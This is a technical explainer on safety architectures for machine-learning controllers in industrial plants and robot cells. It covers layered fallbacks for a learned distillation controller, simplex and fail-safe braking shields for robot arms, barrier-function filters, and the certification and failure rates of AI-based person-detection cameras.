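Each check has a gap. A simulator reproduces only the faults programmed into it. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) used a simulator of a vinyl acetate plant with 36 malfunction scenarios, including heavy rain and failed pumps, but a real plant can fail in other ways. Past data show how the column responded to operators' actions, but not how it would have responded to the controller's. The six months of supervised use did not test the proposals that operators rejected. The 35-day trial was therefore the first long test in which the controller operated the valves without prior approval.

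### Five layers of protection

Sakura's rule was that the learned model should never be the only safety barrier. Because a column cannot simply stop, it needs several layers, each able to act when the previous one fails:

1. Software keeps the learned controller's output within a permitted range and a permitted speed of change. ENEOS Materials uses rule-based limits, though the published accounts do not give their values.
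2. A watchdog, a simple runtime monitor, checks that the controller still works. For example, the controller can send a number that rises by one every second, and the watchdog triggers the fallback when the number stops rising. This catches a crashed program but not a running one with bad output, so the watchdog should also check whether the level has left its normal band.
3. A conventional feedback controller takes over the valve at its present position and brings the level back to the target, even if this wastes steam.
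4. An operator takes over if the conventional controller cannot cope or if the situation calls for a decision that nobody has programmed.
5. An independent safety system shuts the column down when the level or pressure becomes dangerous. It has its own sensors, logic and valves. It might shut off the heat and the feed in a fixed order but keep the cooling on, so that the remaining vapour condenses.

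Yokkaichi kept its existing alarms, interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown equipment. Its staff say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for these two valves, normal operation meant adjustment by hand. The companies do not mention a conventional controller that might hold the level for an hour, even if it wasted steam, so operators may have to take over immediately.

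### A limit and a handover on one valve

The usual conventional controller is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It adds up three terms, which depend on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. For a level controller without the derivative term, a simple version is

valve opening = 2e + I,

where e is the number of percentage points by which the level exceeds its target. The stored value I rises by 0.2 points a minute for each point of error, which removes errors that would otherwise persist.

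Suppose a heating valve is 62% open and the liquid level is 1 point too high. Opening the valve further would lower the level by boiling off more liquid, but a fault makes the learned controller output 95%. The software keeps the valve between 30% and 80% open and limits changes to 3 points per minute, so after one minute the valve is only 65% open. The watchdog then triggers the handover because the controller's output has been far outside the permitted range for a full minute.

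What happens next depends on the stored value I. If the level is still 1 point too high, there are three possibilities:

| How the PID controller sets I before the handover | I | First output | Jump of the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the value from its last use | 40 | 42% | −23 points |
| Follows the learned controller's output | 93 | 95% | +30 points |
| Follows the actual valve position | 63 | 65% | none |

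With the old value of the integral term I, the valve would close by 23 points although the level is already too high. If the integral term followed the learned controller's output, the PID controller would repeat the command that triggered the handover. The integral term must therefore track the valve's actual position, using I = position − 2e.

Running the PID controller in the background without tracking can also make the valve jump at the handover. Suppose its stored value starts at the correct 60, and the learned controller then holds the level 1 point above the target for two hours. The stored value would rise by 24 points, even though the PID controller has no influence on the valve, and the valve would jump by the same amount at the handover. Engineers call this accumulation "windup", and tracking prevents it.

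The complete handover works as follows:

1. While the learned controller is in charge, the PID controller recalculates I every second from the measured valve position and level.
2. The watchdog or an operator triggers the switch, and the software locks out the learned controller.
3. The PID controller starts with an output of 65%, so the valve does not move.
4. As the level falls to its target, the term 2e shrinks to zero and the valve closes to slightly above 63%. The PID controller then continues normally.
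5. An alarm calls the operator. The learned controller stays locked out until a person has found the cause and re-enables it, since otherwise the two controllers could keep taking over from each other.

A plant can rehearse this sequence on a simulator instead of the column. Yokogawa's *Model VP6F1700 Control Function for Field Control Station (for AFV30/AFV40)* (2019) specifies the same control functions for the simulator as for the real control computer.

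### What can defeat the fallback

The layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose they do, and the learned controller sends the level towards a dangerous value once a year. If the PID controller fails to correct this one time in 10, the operator one time in 10 and the safety system one time in 100, an accident happens once in 10,000 years on average.

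A drifting level sensor can disable two of these layers at once. If it reads 10 points too high, the learned controller and the PID controller both hold the true level 10 points too low. The handover between them goes smoothly but does not correct the error, and the operator's screen shows a normal level. If one in ten dangerous events came from this sensor, and neither the PID controller nor the operator ever corrected one, accidents would become about 11 times as frequent, or about one every 900 years. If the safety system used the same sensor, it would not react to those events. A second sensor that works on a different principle can reveal the drift, and so can comparing the measured level with the flows in and out of the column.

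A late handover can also fail. Suppose the safety system shuts the column down when the level is 20 points too high. If the level is rising by 2 points a minute and a valve change takes five minutes to affect it, the level will rise another 10 points after the PID controller takes over. A handover at 5 points leaves some room, but one at 12 points is too late even if the PID controller sets the valve correctly at once. The watchdog should therefore check how fast the level is moving as well as where it is. There are also faults that no controller can correct. If the heat supply fails, opening the heating valve further achieves nothing, and the plant has to shut down.

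The operators may be the weakest layer at Yokkaichi. They used to set the valves about 96 times a day, and after four years of automatic control a recent recruit may never have done so on the real column. Experienced staff know how to run the column without the controller, but when ENEOS Materials adopted it, the company's Masataka Masutani named the retirement of such staff as one of the industry's problems.

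Operators also find it hard to judge when to intervene. During the 35-day trial, several phoned a member of staff to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. No one took over manually. Staff now value these unusual moves as a source of new know-how, but operators cannot easily tell them from faults. Asking for permission takes time, so operators need standing authority to stop the controller, even during a trial whose success is measured in uninterrupted days.

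Regular practice at manual control would use little extra steam. If the controller cuts the steam used to hold the level by 40%, manual control uses 67% more than the controller. Running the valves by hand for one eight-hour shift a month would raise monthly use of that steam by about 0.7%. Operators could practise the dangerous cases, such as a drifting sensor or a late handover, on the simulator that Yokogawa built to train the controller.

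## A learned robot controller backed by a verified stop

Most robot arms can stop within a fraction of a second, so the motion planner on the caliper line can have a simpler fallback than a distillation column. But an arm keeps moving while it brakes, so the fallback has to act while there is still room to stop.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed such a safeguard for the Japanese company Hitachi. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes the project, in which a simulated arm moved a cube to a target while a worker entered its workspace in various ways. The arm's planner had learned by reinforcement learning, which gives no guarantee about any single movement. The engineers used the risk management standard ISO 31000 to work through a list of generic AI risks, and chose countermeasures that act while the arm is running. The result,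 which they call an AI Safety Envelope, surrounds the planner with self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures.

Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how many ended safely and how many ended with the cube at its target. Each measure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable, but its project page gives no rates, so a factory cannot judge how much safety it would gain or how much productivity it would lose. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), the project's conference paper, also relies on simulation and notes that there is little research on safety architectures for learned controllers.

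Even if the controller had completed 10,000 scenarios without a collision, by the rule of three its true collision rate could still have been as high as about one per week of continuous operation at 20 approaches an hour. A builder therefore needs a safety argument that does not depend on counting successful runs.

### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple backup. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software makes a system robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity". The complex controller normally runs the system, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. The backup performs worse, but engineers can verify it. A switch transfers control to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the result as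 a system with the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

The switch needs an exact definition of "can still recover". Let x be the state of the machine, such as the positions and speeds of all joints and of the people nearby. An action u and a disturbance w, such as a person's next movement, lead to the next state f(x, u, w). Let S be the set of states in which nobody is being harmed, and let b(x) be the backup's action in state x. The recoverable set R is then

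R = { x in S : if the backup takes over at x, it keeps the state in S for every possible sequence of disturbances }.

If the learned controller proposes the action u_L, the switching rule is

- use u_L if f(x, u_L, w) is in R for every possible w;
- otherwise use b(x).

A machine that starts in R never leaves it. The rule accepts a learned action only if the next state is certain to be in R, and the backup, by definition, keeps the machine there. This holds even if the learned controller proposes the worst possible action every time.

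R is smaller than S. For example, when the distillation column's level was 12 points too high, the column was still in S but no longer in R, because a handover at that point came too late to prevent a shutdown.

Finding R is usually the hard part. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues look for a mathematical function that marks a boundary the machine cannot cross while the backup is in control. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing backup designs for setting no deadline for returning the machine to a safe course. Robot arms avoid much of this difficulty because their backup is a stop, which ends at a known time. A computer can check each stop individually without computing all of R.

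### One cycle of fail-safe planning

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied this idea to a six-jointed arm. Their learned planner sets a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds. A separate checker, often called a shield, runs every 4 milliseconds:

1. Ordinary software turns the planner's target into a smooth trajectory.
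2. The checker takes the next 4 milliseconds of that trajectory and appends a braking manoeuvre that stays on the same path and ends at standstill.
3. It calculates the space that every link of the arm could occupy during the whole motion, and the space that every part of a person's body could reach in the same time. It assumes that each body part can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap at any time before standstill, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds and the checker stores the new braking manoeuvre.
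5. If they do overlap, the arm follows the braking manoeuvre that the checker verified in the previous cycle.

To make the calculation fast, the checker encloses each arm link and body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Each check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop and runs during the preceding cycle, so it never delays the arm.

The old manoeuvre in step 5 is still safe because its check covered every position the person could reach until the arm stopped. The arm starts at standstill, so by induction it always has a verified stop available. It can break off a stop and resume as soon as a new proposal passes the check. A person can still walk into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as safe.

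This proof does not depend on the planner's training. If the factory retrains the planner and it chooses different paths, the arm may stop more often, but the guarantee still holds. The planner needs robustness and reproducible training to keep the arm productive, though this guarantee does not depend on them. The strict requirements apply instead to the sensors, the checker and the brakes, which perform the safety function.

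### Braking on one axis

The check is easiest to see on a single axis with a fixed obstacle. Suppose the axis brakes at a = 5 m/s² after a delay of t = 0.02 s. From a speed v, it needs the distance

d = vt + v²/(2a).

Suppose the obstacle is 0.20 m away and the axis is moving at 1.0 m/s. For simplicity, assume the axis can change to any accepted speed immediately.

| Proposed speed | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Decision |
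|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.020 m | 0.100 m | 0.120 m | Accept |
| 1.3 m/s | 0.026 m | 0.169 m | 0.195 m | Accept |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.030 m | 0.225 m | 0.255 m | Refuse |

If the planner outputs 1.5 m/s, the checker rejects it and the axis follows its verified stop from 1.0 m/s, which would leave 0.08 m to spare. With a 4-millisecond cycle, one rejection slows the axis by at most 0.02 m/s before the planner can output another speed. A checker that tested only whether the axis was already touching the obstacle would have accepted all three speeds.

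Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the fastest acceptable speed here is about 1.32 m/s. If the obstacle were a person who might approach at 2 m/s, the limit would fall to about 0.35 m/s, because the person would keep moving while the arm brakes.

### Collisions with and without a shield

Thumm and Althoff tested their shield in a simulation that replayed the recorded movements of a person walking up to a workbench and using a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm and the starting time by up to a second. With random targets, the unshielded arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts, and the shielded arm had none. Both reached the target in about 65% of attempts. In another 10% of the shielded arm's attempts, the person walked into it while it was stationary. Its remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

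In a harder task, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The unshielded arm still collided in about a quarter of attempts late in training and never learned to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Each collision ended an attempt early, so the shield also gave the planner more chances to learn.

All of these tests used the same recording of human movement. They show that the software works as intended, but they provide little evidence of whether the 2 m/s limit covers the movements of real workers.

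Newer robot planners often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a filter for such a planner near moving hazards. *CarryOn* (2026) tests another filter on a planner that had already received extra safety training, in tasks where the robot must avoid objects and hands.

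| Test | Attempts with a collision or violation, without filter | With filter | Successful attempts without one, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | 65.6% | 27.3% | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| *CarryOn* | 52.6% | 6.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% |

Both filters prevented many collisions, but they affected the work differently. In the test with moving hazards, overall task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. Many attempts that would have reached the goal after a collision now reached it without one. In the other test, the filter mostly turned unsafe attempts into unfinished ones, and the share of attempts that had no violations but failed at the task rose from about 22% to 68%.

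Neither filter comes close to zero, so a factory could not use either as its only protection for people. *X-Safe* (2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee against collisions for robot arms, but only where the surroundings barely move, so the guarantee does not cover a worker stepping towards the arm.

### A failure rate for a learned model of the person

Fail-safe planning can also use a learned model of the person, but the guarantee then depends on a learned component again. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses camera images to predict a person's movement over the next 0.4 seconds. The method adds a margin around each predicted joint position, calibrated on recorded movements to contain the true position 99.99% of the time. The space the arm has to avoid is typically 7.6 times smaller than under the assumption that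 people can move at 2 m/s in any direction.

A wrong prediction is dangerous only if the arm then hits the person, so the team calculates

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(contact if it fails).

Checks run every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The team's upper limits are 1.3% for the chance that a prediction fails and about 1 in 12 billion for the chance that a contact follows a failed prediction. Multiplying these limits by the number of checks per hour gives an upper limit of 0.95 contacts per million hours, just inside the band for PL d.

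The team estimated the probability of contact by placing the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times, but these placements repeat only 436 failed predictions, and all of the test recordings come from one person. The team also removed recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s. In the simulated factory, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the failure rate rises in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes an hour would be enough to miss PL d.

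The researchers call their result necessary but not sufficient for PL d, partly because the system has only one channel. In tests, a real arm always stopped before the operator could reach it.

### What the stops cost

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) measured how much work a robot arm can do beside a busy person. They recorded the movements of six people assembling parts, stacking blocks and doing other tasks in the workspace of a stationary arm, then simulated how much work the arm would have done under different safety rules.

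| Safety rule | Share of the arm's normal motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if any body part is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop only when the fail-safe check requires it | 59.2% |
| Allow contact that is too gentle to injure | 92.6% |

A fixed stop zone almost halts production in a shared workspace. In tests with a real robot arm and real people, fail-safe planning kept 55.9% of the robot's normal motion, and allowing gentle contact raised this to 93.7%.

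The rule that allows contact sets a lower energy limit when the arm could trap a hand against a table than when it would only push the hand aside. For a tool with an edge, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free to move. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which the team calculated for one contact point on its arm, these limits correspond to about 0.10 m/s and 0.42 m/s. The arm stayed within the limits in all the team's collision tests with measuring devices. However, the limits for sharp tools assume that human skin resembles animal dew claws, and the method assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact.

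Abrupt braking also strains the arm and startles people, and restarting takes time. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the shield intervened in 2.5% of the planner's steps, or about ten times in a full 400-step attempt. They then checked each proposal over its whole duration before the arm started it, and replaced it with a verified alternative if it would probably lead to a stop. This cut interventions to about 0.25% of steps. Choosing random alternatives until one passed did not reduce performance, and moving the original target to a nearby safe point reduced it only slightly.

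A simpler remedy, penalising the planner during training for every stop, worked badly in one of the simulated tasks. A small penalty had no effect. A penalty ten times larger made the planner put avoiding stops above everything else, so it hardly did its job any more.

### Barrier functions and predictive filters

Fail-safe planning replaces a refused action with a stop. Other safety filters change the action as little as possible. The most common kind uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter permits only actions for which

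dh/dt ≥ −γh,

so the machine has to approach the boundary more slowly the closer it gets. If h is the distance p to the obstacle in the one-axis example, the rule becomes v ≤ γp.

The result depends heavily on γ. With γ = 10 per second, the rule permits 2.0 m/s at a distance of 0.20 m, although the axis needs 0.44 m to stop from that speed. With γ = 2, it permits only 0.4 m/s, less than a third of the axis's safe speed at that distance. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which only describes the obstacle, from a valid one, whose rule the machine can always obey with its actual brakes. For a single axis without delay, Kim gives the condition p ≥ v²/(2a), which is the same braking distance as before.

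Kim criticises published demonstrations that skip this step. Many assume the arm can reach any commanded speed instantly. Such an arm can always avoid a fixed obstacle by not moving, so even a crude rule would keep it safe, and the demonstration is not evidence of safety for an arm with mass. In the test near moving hazards, the collision rate was 8 to 37 percentage points higher with a filter based on barrier functions than with the new filter, depending on the conditions.

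A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to what the learned controller proposed and ends in a state known to be safe. This can give the arm more freedom than a stop does, because the arm may also swerve. But the search has to find a solution in every cycle, or the filter needs a stored plan to fall back on. Kim notes that researchers often neglect to prove that a solution will always exist.

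Filters that learn their own boundary can be hard to tune. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a robot that had to pick up a block without knocking over its neighbours. Halving the permitted risk in one learned filter raised the share of unfinished attempts from 4% to 70% and barely improved safety.

Braking is easy to check, which is an advantage for robot arms near people. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), manipulator safety often relies on braking manoeuvres and simple geometric shapes instead of general-purpose safety filters.

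### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof holds only if the person stays within the limits of the model. Thumm and Althoff assume that a person moves at up to 2 m/s, and the 2024 study assumes 1.6 m/s, although both cite the same standard, ISO 13855. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s in the earlier example takes 0.22 seconds to stop, during which a person covers 0.44 m at the higher speed and 0.35 m at the lower one. A worker's hand can move faster than either speed if they trip. The capsules also cover only the body, so a steel bar on someone's shoulder can extend beyond them into space that is treated as empty.

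The arm must also brake as hard as the model predicts. Suppose a heavier casting reduces braking from 5 to 4 m/s². At 1.3 m/s, the checker still calculates a stopping distance of 0.195 m and accepts the motion with an obstacle 0.20 m away. The arm needs 0.237 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.55 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that simplex designs generally have this problem, because a physical fault can change how the machine behaves and invalidate the original backup. A factory should therefore measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load, and repeat the measurement as the brakes wear.

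The checker also depends on sensing, because it can only protect people whose positions are measured. The experiments from 2022 and 2024 used motion capture, which gives far better measurements than most factories have. The camera system from 2026 takes about 66 milliseconds to process an image, enough time for a person to move 13 cm at 2 m/s. It also assumes that exactly one person is present. The proof assumes that the separate problems of detecting people and determining how much distance to keep from them are already solved.

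Finally, standstill has to be safe, which it isn't for a two-legged robot that falls when it stops or an arm that has already trapped a hand. In the 2024 study, the arm dealt with trapping by reacting to the measured force within 100 milliseconds.

Production pressure can undo this protection. When an arm completes 59% of its normal motion, its operators have a reason to relax the settings, and the assumed speed of a person is easy to change. If someone lowers it from 2 to 1 m/s, the required distance at an arm speed of 1.0 m/s shrinks from 0.56 m to 0.34 m, and the arm stops much less often. But if a worker then approaches at 2 m/s, the arm will still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when they make contact, even though the checker would report the motion as verified.

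These studies did not examine whether operators do this, but the incentive is strong enough to plan for. The factory can lock the settings and require a new risk assessment before anyone changes them. It can also log every refused proposal so engineers can see where retraining the planner or moving the workbench might reduce stops.

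## Cameras that detect people near machines

A verified stop protects only workers whose positions the robot's controller knows. On the caliper line, the person detector has to supply those positions. The stop is still available if the motion planner fails, but without the detector nothing triggers it.

Robot cells often use speed and separation monitoring, in which the controller continually compares the distance to the nearest person with the robot's stopping distance. The robot usually runs at full speed when the area is clear, slows as a person approaches and stops when someone or something gets too close (Sensory Robotics, 2026). Sensory Robotics, an American start-up, measures distance by timing reflected light, so a passing cart can also stop the robot. A learned detector can tell the cart from a person and let the robot carry on.

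A camera mounted on a forklift moves with the hazard. Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV's *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a German guide to detection systems for forklifts and similar trucks, puts the number of reportable accidents with such vehicles in Germany in 2023 at 18,491. Seven people died and 294 permanently lost their ability to work. The guide describes cameras that use machine learning to warn the driver about people but not about shelves. They can also slow the truck automatically, but the driver always remains responsible. The guide states that one networked system can cut the risk of accidents by a third, but cites no study.

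### The separation distance

The formula for the minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people:

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches the robot, and v_r is the speed at which the robot approaches the person.
- t_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes engage.
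- t_s is the stopping time, from then until standstill.
- B is the robot's braking distance, which is v_r t_s / 2 if it brakes at a constant rate.
- C is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves at 1.0 m/s and takes 0.4 s to stop, and the allowances C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.2 m.

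| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot stands still | 0.80 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.30 m | 2.08 m |

Each additional tenth of a second in reaction time adds 26 cm to the floor space needed on every side of the robot. A detector that needs several images before it reacts therefore leaves the factory with less usable space.

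Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, timed a camera prototype over 10,000 cycles. It took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to turn an image into a decision, and 58 in the slowest cycle. The formula must use the slowest time, because a person may step forward during that cycle. A later cycle could be slower still, so the prototype triggers an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds a fixed time limit. The designer can then use that limit in the formula.

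The team's own distance rule is less convincing. A language model helped derive it from a safety standard, and the team leaves it to engineers to check. The rule multiplies the relative speed by the signal delay and adds 1.5 times the braking distance. For the robot in the table, with a delay of 58 milliseconds, this gives 0.45 m. The full formula gives 0.99 m even without allowances. The results differ because the person walks another 0.64 m while the robot brakes, and the team's rule allows only 0.10 m for that.

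### Why accuracy per image is not a safety figure

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a neural network that detects people for a robot arm in a hall they share with automated vehicles. The arm should stop for people but keep working when a vehicle passes. The researchers collected 2,520 images, many of them deliberately difficult, in which people appeared 7,532 times. The network missed 1,897 of these, or 25%.

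Their target was PL b, which allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. They calculated that nine consecutive images would be enough:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004 < 0.00001

They add that this holds only if the images are statistically independent. That condition fails in the situations they found most troublesome. Somebody tying a shoe stays bent over for several seconds, and a large box can hide the person carrying it all the way across the cell.

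The comparison also sets a probability for one group of nine images against a limit expressed as a rate per hour. If people enter the cell 20 times an hour and each entry gives the detector nine images in which to react, the result is about 80 failures per million hours, eight times the limit for PL b. Eleven images would bring the rate below that limit, but the calculation would still assume that the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next.

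Waiting for more images also takes time. At ten images a second, the ninth arrives 0.8 s after the first. If the designer has to allow for a person being detected only in the ninth image, the reaction time in the example rises from 0.1 s to 0.9 s and the separation distance from 1.30 m to 3.38 m.

A simple model separates the two kinds of miss. Let q be the share of entries in which something hides the person from the network throughout, such as an unfamiliar protective suit. In all other entries, the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the rest. With n images per entry,

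P(entry missed) = q + (1 − q) pⁿ.

If p is 5% and n is 10, the second term is negligible. If q is 1 in 100,000, it determines practically the whole result, and taking a hundred images instead of ten would change nothing. With 20 entries an hour, the rate is

20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002 dangerous failures per hour,

or one every 5,000 hours. This is 200 times the limit for PL d.

A detector with better accuracy per image can even be the more dangerous one:

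| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which it misses the person | 5% | 0.1% |
| How the misses are distributed | Almost all scattered at random | All in entries it misses completely |
| Entries missed completely | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy for B and 95% for A, even though B would leave somebody unprotected every 50 hours.

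Testers measuring how often a detector misses an entry completely have to count entries, not images, because a thousand images of one worker crossing the cell amount to one trial. By the rule of three, showing that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 entries takes 300,000 entries without a complete miss, or 15,000 hours at 20 entries an hour. A detector that passed this test would still be far from PL d.

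### Postures, clothing, dust and glare

Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the dangerous situations into three groups. In the first, something covers part or all of the person, often a box they are carrying. In the second, the person is in an unusual posture, such as lying or crouching, which is a problem because most training datasets show people standing or walking. In the third, the person looks unfamiliar, for example because they are wearing a fire protection suit. On a line that handles molten aluminium, the people closest to the danger may routinely wear such suits.

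The researchers give only an overall miss rate, 25%, and not a separate rate for each group. That figure comes from a hard test, so it does not predict how often the detector would miss someone on an ordinary day. They had not yet tested their remedies, which include a conventional motion detector. Huang and colleagues included a partly hidden worker in their trials but published only computing times for this case, which do not show whether the network found the worker.

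Figures for dust and glare are even scarcer. Kurzidem and colleagues listed airborne particles and lighting among the conditions their detector has to handle, but reported no results for either. According to the forklift guide, adjusting a camera's exposure can markedly improve detection in backlight, at dusk or in strong sun. A camera that nobody has adjusted for its workplace may therefore miss more people than it did in the manufacturer's tests.

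A factory can run some of these tests itself with the machine switched off. Staff in the clothing used on that line could crouch, lie down, carry boxes and approach from the side where the sun comes in. These tests cannot show that the failure rate is as low as PL d requires, but they can quickly reveal a posture or clothing in which the network misses a person every time.

### What certified cameras have had to prove

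At least two cameras that use machine learning to detect people have passed a formal assessment. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the Czech company's NeuraSafe camera had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Technický týdeník, a Czech technical weekly, adds that TÜV issued the certification. NeuraSafe slows a robot when someone enters an orange zone and stops it when they enter a red one.

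Neither account mentions a conventional sensor backing up the network, so the network apparently performs the safety function itself. But both omit the details a buyer would need most, such as the share of people the camera misses and the postures, clothing and lighting the assessor tested. It is therefore unclear how thoroughly the assessor examined the network's recognition of people, in addition to examining the hardware and development process.

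SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c, so it would not be enough for the caliper robot, which needs at least PL d. The certificate does not support Technický týdeník's conclusion that a workplace guarded by NeuraSafe is truly safe. Invanta promotes its sensors for presses, crushers and robot lines, where many hazards require a higher level than SIL 1. The company says it is working on higher levels.

The second camera went through a different kind of assessment. According to LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified*, the German accident insurer for the construction industry certified this camera in March 2025 under two sets of test principles. The current editions came into force in February 2026, after that certificate. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) sets these conditions:

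| Condition | What the test covers |
|---|---|
| Posture | Standing or kneeling, seen from the front, side or back |
| Clothing | Everyday clothes, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet |
| Concealment | About a third of the body |
| Light | 50 to 80,000 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to bright sunshine |
| Air and weather | No heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke |
| Detection time | At most 300 milliseconds, according to the maker's documents |
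| Machine | Stationary |

The camera must detect the person in every trial. It must also ignore a cylinder about the height of a kneeling person, even when the cylinder is the colour of a high-visibility vest. The cylinder test can reveal whether a network has learned to look for orange cloth instead of a human shape.

The minimum number of detections is between 60 and about 200, depending on how one reads the required combinations of position, posture and clothing. By the rule of three, even 200 detections without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below 1.5% for people in the tested positions, postures and clothing. At 20 entries an hour, a 1.5% miss rate would leave someone undetected about every three hours. The test therefore cannot establish a performance level, though it can reveal a poor camera.

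DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026) divides assistance systems into classes. A camera that only warns the driver is in class B. A camera that also brakes the machine is in class C if the manufacturer does not rely on the braking to reduce the risk. Neither has to reach a PL or SIL, and the user keeps full responsibility. If the manufacturer does rely on the braking, the same function is in class D and has to meet ISO 13849-1 in full.

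The function that the insurer tested in the LUIS camera thus includes the network, but the certificate gives no safety level. LUIS Technology's *The world's first safe AI camera* presents another model, which has protected hardware and continuous self-diagnosis and also warns the driver. LUIS describes intervention in braking and acceleration as an aim, and gives no PL or SIL.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a moving truck can stop in time either. Suppose a forklift reverses at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the system reacts in 0.3 s and the truck brakes at 2 m/s², the system must detect the person at least 4.8 m away, before any allowances. At 5 m/s, that distance rises to 12.2 m, but the test requires detection only out to about 10 m. For automatic braking to work, the factory must limit the truck's speed to suit the camera's range.

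Sensors that react to any object have reached higher performance levels. Motion and Mechatronics' *Robot Safety is Now 3D* (2026) reports that an ultrasonic sensor from Sonair is certified for uses up to PL d. The older SafetyEYE camera system is also suitable for PL d, according to Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system*, but it needs at least 300 lux of light. Because these sensors only detect that something has entered a space, nobody has to prove that they recognise a person in a fire suit, but they also stop the machine for a cart.

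### What the sensor standards leave open

IEC 61496, the main standard for protective sensors, covers light curtains, laser scanners and some camera systems. Testers hold a test piece, typically a cylinder of a specified size, in the protected area, and the sensor must detect it. This method works for light curtains because they react to anything that blocks their beams. A light curtain that detects a thin rod will also detect an arm, regardless of the sleeve's appearance.

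Testers need real people or realistic dummies to test a learned detector, because a cylinder cannot represent a person to it. In DGUV Test's procedure, the camera has to ignore the cylinder. A network that detects one person may still miss another.

The technical specification IEC TS 62998-1 addresses the problem more directly. According to BSI, the British standards body, it defines performance classes for sensors in line with the existing PL and SIL scales, without linking them to the sensor types in IEC 61496. It focuses particularly on how dependable detection is and how the environment affects it. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes how the specification was used for a conventional scanner that has to work in fog, rain and snow. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a European draft based on the specification.

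Kurzidem and colleagues used the specification to set their PL b target, but had to look elsewhere for a method to develop the network. They say that no standard yet gives explicit methods for using machine learning in safety-critical applications. Machinery standards mostly hold learned components to the same requirements as ordinary software and give little guidance on suitable models, metrics or ways to fix errors. Engineers therefore still have to decide how many different people to include in a test and how to count correlated misses.

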